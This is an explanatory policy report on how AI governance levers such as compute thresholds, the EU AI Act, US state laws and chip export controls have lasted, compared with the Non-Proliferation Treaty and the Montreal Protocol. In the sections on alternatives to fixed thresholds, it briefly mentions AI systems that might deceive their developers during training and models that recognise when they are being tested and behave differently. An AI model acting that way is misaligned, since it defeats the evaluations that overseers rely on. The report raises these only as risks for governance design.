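# How long AI governance measures last compared with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol

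## What AI governance levers are, and what it means for one to last

AI governance is the mix of laws, company policies and public bodies meant to influence how people build and use artificial intelligence. Between 2022 and 2024, governments and companies created four main tools for governing the most advanced models: compute thresholds, export controls on chips, developers' safety frameworks and government safety institutes. Within a few years, technical change had made parts of these tools outdated. In some places the people in charge had weakened or scrapped them, while legislators elsewhere had written some of them into law. Two older agreements on dangerous technology, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, have stayed in force for decades.

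That contrast may be less clear than it looks. It depends largely on what counts as lasting, since a rule can remain formally in force for fifty years and have very little effect.

### The four AI levers

A lever is a rule, pledge or institution intended to steer AI development. The term is deliberately broad, covering both a European regulation backed by fines and a document on a company's website.

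A compute threshold is an amount of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) above which legal duties begin. President Joe Biden set one at 10²⁶ operations in an executive order of October 2023, and the European Union set a lower one, 10²⁵, in its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), companies above the American threshold had to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. Above the European threshold, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Training compute is easy to measure but "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" (*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024), so a threshold works best as a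 first filter to pick out models worth a closer look.

The export controls came earlier, in October 2022, when the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The department wanted to keep the computing power behind advanced AI away from China's military.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The aim was for companies to decide how they would respond before they had a finished product and a commercial reason to ignore the danger.

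Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, around the time of the AI summit at Bletchley Park, and both have since changed their names. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists the institutes' purposes as measuring risks, improving the science of testing, sharing research and helping countries develop a shared view of the dangers.

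### The two treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. The five that had tested a weapon before 1967 keep theirs but promise to negotiate towards disarmament, and all parties get access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, checks compliance. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 countries, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council. Wasil and colleagues point out that the agency cannot punish anyone itself.

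Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, after scientists had linked chlorofluorocarbons to the thinning of the ozone layer, which shields life on earth from ultraviolet light. These chemicals were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Parties to the protocol must cut their production and consumption of listed chemicals on a fixed schedule.

| Case | Start | Legal form | Who can end it, and how |
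|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | US: October 2023. EU: August 2024 | US: presidential order. EU: regulation binding in every member state | US: any president, with a new order. EU: Parliament and Council, by amending the Act |
| US chip export controls | October 2022 | Federal regulation | The Commerce Department, with a new rule, or Congress, with a statute |
| Safety frameworks | September 2023 | Company policy, voluntary at the start | The company, by rewriting or dropping it |
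| Safety institutes | November 2023 | Offices inside government departments | The government of the day, by reorganising, or the legislature, by withholding money |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | In force March 1970 | Treaty | No single state. Each can leave on three months' notice, with a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind its decision |
| Montreal Protocol | Agreed September 1987, in force January 1989 | Treaty | No single state. Each can leave on one year's notice, once four years have passed since it took on the first controls |

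Most of the AI levers depend on one decision-maker. The American order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), was issued under "the authority vested in me as President by the Constitution and the laws", and the next president had the same authority. He used it to rescind the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. By contrast, when a state leaves a treaty, the treaty still binds the other parties.

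On paper, the EU threshold in the table is harder to get out of than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Any government can leave the treaty in three months. Repealing the threshold takes a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both Parliament and Council, which would normally take longer. If the treaty has held its members better than most AI levers have held theirs, the length of the notice period can't be the reason.

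### Training compute, FLOP and inference compute

Two of the four AI levers depend on counting computation. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by showing it data and repeatedly adjusting the parameters until its output improves. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point.

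FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. Compute thresholds use the total, and chip export controls use speed because they apply to hardware. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Reaching the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take roughly a thousand such chips running for a year, and the American figure of 10²⁶ would take ten thousand. Real training runs fall well short of a chip's top speed, so the actual number of chips needed is higher.

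Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds equals about twenty months of growth, and a fixed threshold that covers only the largest models one year will cover many ordinary ones a few years later.

There is disagreement about which computation to count. Developers first train a model on a very large body of data (pre-training), then refine it on smaller, more targeted data (fine-tuning and related methods). The EU Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, favour adding all of this together, including the computation used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count pre-training alone. They wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and that other firms fine-tune the same model so often that nobody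 could keep measuring it. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, so a count that ignores them would miss much of what makes a model capable. The 1% figure also predates the reasoning models of late 2024 onwards, for which developers use much more computation after pre-training.

Inference compute is the computation that a trained model uses each time it works on a task. As a rough rule, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, while use takes about two operations per parameter for each token the model processes. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European line. A short answer of 500 tokens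 then takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the company lets the model work through a million tokens on a hard problem, trying approaches and checking them, the inference compute rises 2,000-fold to 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the result may be much better. The training compute stays the same, so a regulator who looks only at that number would miss the change.

### Obsolescence, reversal and dilution

A rule can fail to last in three ways, which a hypothetical law can illustrate. Suppose a government wants to stop people filming their neighbours with drones. Only heavy drones can carry a good camera, so it requires a licence for any drone heavier than 250 grams.

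Obsolescence means that a rule stays in force but, because of technical change, no longer covers what it was meant to cover. For example, a law might restrict only heavier drones, to stop people from filming their neighbours. Ten years later, a 100-gram drone can film in high definition. The law is unchanged and the police still enforce it, but it doesn't apply to the new drone.

Reversal happens when those with authority over a rule repeal it, stop enforcing it or let it lapse. In the drone case, a new government gets parliament to repeal the law.

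Dilution means a rule or body still exists, but its content, powers or resources shrink. For example, Parliament might keep the drone law and the licensing office but cut the office from forty inspectors to six.

All of this can happen to the same law. Light drones make it look pointless, so a minister cuts back the office, and hardly anyone objects when a later government proposes repeal. Counting only repeals would date the end of that law years too late. The same can happen to an AI lever. A threshold may miss the models that matter while the office that reads the notifications loses its staff.

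Political scientists use the term "drift" for something close to obsolescence. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, define it as a large change in a policy's effects that happens because the world changed and the rule did not. The standard example is a minimum wage that isn't linked to inflation, which buys less each year without any vote to cut it. Drift is gradual and hard to see, so it suits people who dislike a popular rule, since they can weaken it by blocking updates without having to win a repeal. Because obsolescence can be deliberate, it matters a lot whether a rule comes with an easy way to revise it. The EU threshold does, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out, because the Commission can change the number by delegated act, a legal route that needs no full approval by Parliament.

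Drift is a wider idea than obsolescence, because it includes rules whose reach grows. In two of the four American cases that Galvin and Hacker study, welfare and disability insurance, the programmes expanded. A compute threshold's reach can shrink and grow at the same time. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms allow capable models to fall under a fixed threshold, while cheaper computing pushes smaller and smaller firms above it. The first effect is obsolescence, while the second puts an unintended burden on small firms and gives them a reason to want the rule removed.

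Revisions are hard to classify because the same legal act can be dilution in one case and not in another. If the Commission raised its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ because testing had shown that the models in between pose little risk, which is one of the reasons Heim and Koessler give for raising a threshold, that would not be dilution. It would be if those models were still dangerous and the Commission had simply tired of complaints from industry. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (2000), in *Is Distributive Justice a Necessary Condition for a High Level of Regime Robustness?*, draw a similar line for international agreements. An agreement is intact if members change its detailed rules and go on complying, but a change to its underlying principles normally counts against its robustness.

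### Measuring durability

Durability is how long a rule keeps both its legal force and its intended effect. Four things need measuring, and they can come apart.

Years in force is the easiest aspect of durability to measure. *The Quest for Durability* (Jordan and Moore, 2020), a study of climate policy, finds no agreed minimum but reports that scholars often look for survival through at least one electoral cycle. The American compute threshold lasted less than fifteen months. The second aspect is strength of content, meaning what the rule requires and whether it requires more or less than it used to. The third is the share of relevant actors the rule covers, which depends on who counts as relevant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, covers nearly every state in the world but not every state with nuclear weapons.

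Effect on the harm is the hardest to judge, because it means comparing the world with one in which the rule never existed. Nobody can count the AI disasters that a safety test prevented. With ozone, we can at least measure how much of the harmful chemicals has been phased out. *Lessons for COP30*, an article on the environmental site Earth.Org, credits the Montreal Protocol with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

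A treaty can last for decades without preventing the harm it was meant to prevent. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, bans biological weapons and has most of the world's states as members. The Soviet Union, a member, secretly developed them anyway until defectors exposed the programme. The convention has no formal inspection process and, as Wasil and colleagues recount, failed to detect the violation. It failed in the case that mattered most, though it may still have kept other governments from trying to develop the weapons.

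Long life can even be a bad sign, since some policies may survive because they are "so ineffectual that no one bothers to oppose them", a possibility that Jordan and Moore take from earlier work on climate law. Hasenclever and colleagues avoid this problem by counting an agreement as brittle if its members generally ignore it, however old it is. They also distinguish stability, the tendency to endure for whatever reason, from robustness, the capacity to withstand an outside shock. On their scale, an agreement is highly robust if, after a shock, members comply as much as before and its principles are unchanged. It is moderately robust if either compliance falls or the principles change, weakly robust if both happen, and not robust if cooperation collapses.

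Nobody can therefore rank an agreement that has not faced a crisis against one that has survived one, which makes it hard to compare AI levers with the two treaties. Governments and scholars know how the treaties performed over decades, but the oldest AI lever only turned four in October 2026. Choosing these two treaties also creates a selection problem, because they are famous partly for having lasted. Jordan and Moore criticize research on durable policies for too often starting from the survivors and working backwards, which reveals little about similarly designed policies that did not last. The comparison therefore has to include treaties that collapsed or lost members.

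Age may also directly help a rule last, if people come to depend on the rule and defend it. Political scientists call this policy feedback, though Patashnik and Zelizer (2013) warn in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that such support is far from automatic. If rules are most at risk in their early years, then to be fair we should compare them at the same age. By the spring of 1974, the Non-Proliferation Treaty had been in force for four years. France and China, two of its five recognised nuclear powers, had not joined and would not until 1992. India, also outside the treaty, tested a nuclear device that May.

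## Training-compute thresholds

Of the two original compute thresholds, American and European, only the European one is still law. Its value hasn't changed since negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, which is a sign of durability but also what critics complain about most.

Regulators chose training compute largely because it was practical. Their concern was dangerous abilities, such as hacking or designing weapons, but nobody can test a model for these before it exists. A developer can calculate training compute in advance from the number of chips it plans to use and how long it will run them, so a government can learn about a powerful model before its training is finished. Heim and Koessler (2024) added that outsiders can check the figure, because the company that rents out the chips knows how much computation it supplied without seeing the customer's code.

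The measure also had to be related to danger. The case for this relied on scaling laws, which are statistical patterns showing that models trained with more compute predict text more accurately, and such models tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them, and people also rely on them more, so their mistakes do more harm. None of these links is exact, but together they made the rule hard to cheat, because a company that cut its compute to stay under the threshold would usually end up with a weaker model. Since computation is expensive, a high threshold also exempted universities and small companies without having to define "small company".

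### The American order

Executive Order 14110 rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the government if they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and how they were protecting the model's weights (its parameters) from theft. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, because a small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen.

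The order told the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions regularly so that they would keep up with technology. In September 2024 the department proposed a detailed rule that would require quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when President Donald Trump took office in January 2025 and rescinded the order. Three days later he signed another order, which told agencies to review what they had done under the old one.

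Technical change had little to do with the order's repeal. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal it, calling it a hindrance to innovation, months before anyone could say whether 10²⁶ was the right threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training runs, estimates that the first released model above the threshold was xAI's Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. The reporting duty had ended about a month earlier, though xAI may have had to report Grok 3 while training it. The threshold was not obsolete when the order was repealed, and the power to update it did not prevent the repeal.

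### The European threshold

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out more than one way for a general-purpose model (one that can handle many different tasks) to be classified as having "systemic risk". Tests may show that it has "high impact capabilities", or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law also presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can therefore classify a model below this threshold, but it has to single out that model and justify the decision, while a model above the threshold is covered unless its provider can successfully argue against the classification.

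Article 51 also requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts changing the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. A delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which is an easy procedure by European standards. The Commission has nonetheless been slow to use it. The threshold in the official text was still 10²⁵ at the end of July 2026, and nobody had reported an amendment by late November.

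In July 2025 the Commission was planning to brief member states that September on updating the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted a higher number to relieve their own firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risks, also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). But in April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*), who saw a conflict between keeping up with the market and giving companies a predictable law.

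Bertuzzi reports that France and Germany wanted lighter burdens on local firms, a motive that would make a higher threshold look like a weakening of the rules. Bengio also wanted the threshold revised, though he is very unlikely to have had the same motive.

Meanwhile the law around the threshold got stronger. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security and outside testing, and sent other questions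 to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data. If the answers aren't good enough, the Commission can evaluate a model itself.

Its capacity to do that is doubtful. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If tens of models cross the threshold within months, as Bertuzzi expected in April, each will get less attention even without a budget cut.

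Still, European legislators have already had one chance to weaken the threshold and left it unchanged. In July 2026 they amended the AI Act to give companies more time to meet its requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI. The amendments did not change the obligations for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

### State laws and the move to revenue

In the United States, state legislatures have used the compute threshold that Trump dropped. California's first bill, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing in part that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models would give people a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold and counts computation used for later fine-tuning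 as well as the original training. But its heavier duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that introduced California's revenue test.

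| Rule | Trigger | Who can change the number | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for biological models) | Commerce Department | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ FLOP, or a decision by the Commission | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | State legislature | In force since January 2026 |
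| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | State legislature | Takes effect in January 2027 |

As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies keep crossing a fixed compute threshold, and the revenue test is a more direct way to exempt them. But a start-up could raise billions from investors and train a very powerful model while earning almost no revenue. California would still require such a company to report serious incidents and publish some information about its models, but would exempt it from the duties meant for the biggest developers.

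California's update procedure is weaker than the European one. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

### Why a fixed number covers too much and too little

Better algorithms keep lowering the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, a model that once took *C* operations to train takes *C*/*r*ᵗ after *t* years.

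A model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP when the European negotiators agreed on that threshold could be matched with far less compute three years later. If the requirement falls threefold each year, an equally capable model needs about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or 27 times less. If it falls sixfold each year, the model needs about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 216 times less. The second figure is even below 10²³ FLOP, which the Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose, as described in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

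The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls nearly threefold a year, with a 95% range of five to fourteen months. Across that range, a capability that first takes 10²⁵ FLOP would take between 6.8 × 10²² and 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years later, a gap of about 25 times. Sixfold a year is slightly faster than the fastest rate in that range. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the measured gain appears only in very large training runs, and that small models have improved much more slowly. If so, the simple formula overstates how quickly a capability can be achieved with less compute than a threshold specifies.

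DeepSeek-V3 is a useful check on the estimates because its developer, a Chinese company, published the details in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, took around 2 × 10²⁵. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was clearly better than GPT-4 and matched a later, stronger version of it on many tasks. So the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell by at least a factor of six in 21 months, or nearly threefold a year. This is only one pair of models, and V3 benefited from training partly on the output of another DeepSeek model, but the decline roughly matches the estimates.

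DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million in rented chip time, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. At the same price per operation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $17 million. That is a lot for a university department, but a well-funded start-up could afford it, so the threshold no longer exempts small developers as its designers hoped.

As training budgets grow, more models exceed a fixed compute threshold. At fourfold growth a year, a developer that used 10²⁵ FLOP on its largest model would use 6.4 × 10²⁶ three years later. By mid-2025, when the Commission published its guidelines for the 10²³ marker, at least 201 models were above 10²³, and Epoch AI had counted over 30 above 10²⁵. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts with 90% confidence that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and between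 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶.

How much it matters if old abilities drop below the threshold depends on what the threshold is for. Models as capable as GPT-4 have been widely available for years without causing a catastrophe, so a regulator that loses sight of new ones at that level has probably not lost much. Losing sight of more dangerous abilities later would be more serious. For example, a model trained in 2026 with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP might be able to break into well-defended computer systems. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, others could build an equally capable model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP in about three and a half years. If it falls sixfold a year, they could do so in a little over two. If the ability is still dangerous by then, the threshold will no longer cover all the models that have it, and raising the threshold would bring that point forward.

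### Gains that training compute leaves out

Efficiency gains happen during training, but a developer can also make a model more capable afterwards by using more inference compute. In December 2024 ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a test of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model at two compute settings. The model scored 75.7% at the lower setting and 87.5% at the higher one, which used about 172 times as much computation per puzzle. Training compute was the same both times.

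This is a problem for regulators because a company that tests a model before release has to decide how much inference compute to allow, and a later user with a bigger budget may get abilities out of it that the testers never saw. Someone might also spend heavily on running a model from below the threshold and match the results of a model above it. But training is a one-off cost, while users pay for inference each time, so people without much money or many chips can't do this on a large scale.

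A more capable model doesn't always take more compute to train. Epoch AI found in 2025 that GPT-5, OpenAI's best model when it came out that August, had probably taken less training compute than the weaker GPT-4.5, released six months before. OpenAI had started from a smaller model and put more effort into later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute again.

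Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate answers written by a much larger one, also weakens the link. In January 2025 DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 examples, mostly from its reasoning model R1, and released a family of small models that were unusually good at mathematics. The European recitals count the computation used to generate synthetic data, but that's a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the large model. And if the answers come from another company's service, the developer of the small model can't know how much computation went into training the large one. The original version of New York's RAISE Act had a clause for distilled models that cost more than $5 million.

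The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler knew of no fine-tuning in 2024 that took more than about 14% of the original compute, apart from one small robotics model. So hardly anyone who modifies a model will count as a provider, even if the changes make it considerably more capable or remove its safeguards.

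### Is it enough for a threshold to be a filter?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, collected many of these objections in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a threshold fixed in law is likely to fail. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023 that the much smaller Llama 3 8B overtook within months. By the six-operations rule, Llama 3 8B took about a fifth as much compute to train.

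Heim and Koessler thought she had misunderstood the purpose of the thresholds. They agreed that compute is a poor guide to which precautions a model needs, but they wanted to use it only as a first filter, with tests of the models themselves to determine the precautions. A first filter can be crude because, if it catches a harmless model, the company runs some tests and the regulator takes no further action. They pointed out that the American order and the AI Act mostly used their thresholds this way. They also thought that improvements in efficiency would weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, leaving time to adjust.

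Using a compute threshold as a first filter before further testing works well for harmless models above the threshold. It works less well for dangerous models below it, because they never reach the tests that could identify them. The EU AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

Heim and Koessler's side has a better argument about timing. A new ability usually appears first in the largest models, which are above any reasonable threshold. By the time models trained with less compute can do the same, regulators will have known about the ability for two or three years, giving hospitals, banks and software companies time to prepare. On this view, a threshold is meant to warn of new dangers rather than track old ones. This is a fair defence as long as the largest training runs still produce the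 most capable models, though GPT-5 was a minor exception.

Hooker was closer to the truth about the adjustments. Everyone involved knew by mid-2025 that the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold needed review, and the Commission had the legal power to act alone, but sixteen months later the threshold had not changed.

### What could replace a fixed number

AThreshold could also move automatically if it were defined relative to the largest training run so far. It might, for example, cover every model within a factor of ten of that run. Kumar and Manning estimated that this rule would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year up to 2028, which would keep the regulator's workload manageable. But a relative threshold can drop a dangerous model because someone else has trained a bigger one, even though the first model is no less dangerous. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which companies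 often keep secret, and a competitor's run might change a developer's obligations halfway through training.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), propose regulating the company rather than the model. The rules would apply to developers with certain features, such as a high level of spending on AI research, and would cover how the whole organisation manages its risks. Regulators would not have to decide which computation belongs to which model. The rules would also cover risks that arise before release, such as systems that might deceive their own developers during training, for which a rule that applies only at release would come too late. The revenue tests in California and New York partly follow this approach, though both states also kept the compute threshold. The obvious weakness is that such rules could miss a small company with a powerful model,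 and distillation makes such companies more likely.

Lawmakers could also impose duties based directly on a model's abilities. Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests are a better guide to risk than compute. But the tests are hard to do, and most results come after training, when the developer has already spent the money. The tests may also be getting less reliable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of when someone is testing them (*OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, The Free Press Journal). A model that recognises a test might behave differently. Article 51 already allows the Commission to classify models by capability, so if the tests were good enough, the compute threshold in Europe could be reduced to a reporting duty without a new law.

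The newest proposal is from Pachocki (2026), who published some of OpenAI's internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026 and argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half every time, its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also known as the cross-entropy loss. With natural logarithms, a perplexity of 2 is a loss of 0.69.

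OpenAI scored GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at 0.91. The company says it began to see major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8, and Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on a limit that they won't cross until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea.

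Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it measures prediction error directly. Scaling laws connect compute to prediction error and, less firmly, prediction error to ability, so perplexity needs only the second connection. If a company finds a way to train the same model with a third of the compute, the model's perplexity doesn't change. A researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, made this point in a personal capacity, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* as calling the measure "directionally much better than just compute".

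But perplexity shares compute's biggest weakness, which is that it misses improvements made after pre-training. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet GPT-5.2 was much more capable, mostly because of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated the two models as nearly the same. Perplexity scores have improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the claim, common in 2024 and 2025, that pre-training had reached its limits now looks premature. Both perplexity and compute may therefore be more informative than they were.

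Pachocki admits the problem with reasoning, and Mint's *Explained* lists other difficulties he raised: companies use different test data, the score doesn't correspond to any particular task, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Near that minimum, a small improvement in the score could mean a large jump in ability, which is a bad property for a safety limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's head of AI objected that scores from different laboratories aren't directly comparable. Companies also split text into tokens differently, which alone changes the score. A law would have to specify the test text, how it is split into tokens and who runs the test. The text would have to stay secret, because a developer could lower its score by training on it.

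This is currently an idea for an agreement among companies, and Pachocki gave no initial limit or date. OpenAI had also sent policymakers a blueprint for federal law earlier in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* found that the blueprint gave much more detail on how federal rules would override state rules than on how to define the thresholds.

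## US export controls on AI chips

American export controls restrict who can get the chips used to train AI models. The European compute threshold, which is based on the amount of arithmetic in a training run, hasn't changed since 2023, but the US government has rewritten its chip rules almost every year since October 2022. Some of the changes closed gaps that chip designers and Chinese buyers had found. Others let Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, sell more to China.

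### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office in the Commerce Department, issues the rules and rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. The older H100 has the same TPP because the two chips differ mainly in their memory. Both run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but those numbers are half as long, so the TPP stays the same and a manufacturer can't lower it by quoting a different precision.

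BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could get around the TPP limit by replacing one large chip with several small ones. Suppose a chip of 800 mm² has a TPP of 15,000, and a manufacturer sells it as four quarters. Each quarter has a TPP of 3,750, below the main limit of 4,800. But its density is still 18.75, far above the limit of 5.92 that applies to smaller chips.

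Exporting a chip above the technical limits to certain destinations requires a licence. BIS can review applications with a presumption of denial, case by case, or with a presumption of approval, so officials can change how many chips reach a country without changing the limits. Before November 2026 the requirement covered about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It also covered companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

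The United States can enforce these controls because few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the leading ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Both depend on American tools, software or components. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad if American technology went into making them. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the rule to more foreign-made items and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to run at full speed (Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024)).

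This leverage depends on allies' cooperation, which the United States has had to negotiate separately with the Netherlands and Japan because chip-exporting countries have no equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which governments coordinate nuclear exports. The leverage also depends on chip factories knowing who their customers are. In October 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made processor inside an AI chip from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, although US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. The order had apparently come through another Chinese company. Three months later BIS told chip factories to presume that an advanced chip needs a licence unless they could show otherwise.

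### Redesigned chips

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure much like TPP and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with its links slowed to 400. In 2023 it added the H800, a similarly modified version of the H100. Both were legal, and DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, its unusually efficient model.

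In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added one for performance density. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes this change as a response to the use of many smaller chips in place of one restricted chip. Any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 now needed a licence, regardless of its link speed. A second tier covered weaker chips, with thresholds that Export Compliance Daily gives as a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

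Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under both limits. Its processor was much slower than the H100's, but its memory was faster, at 4 terabytes a second against 3.35. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a model is generating text. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for inference, at a time when developers were starting to get large gains from inference compute. The BIS limits had again missed something important, in this case memory speed.

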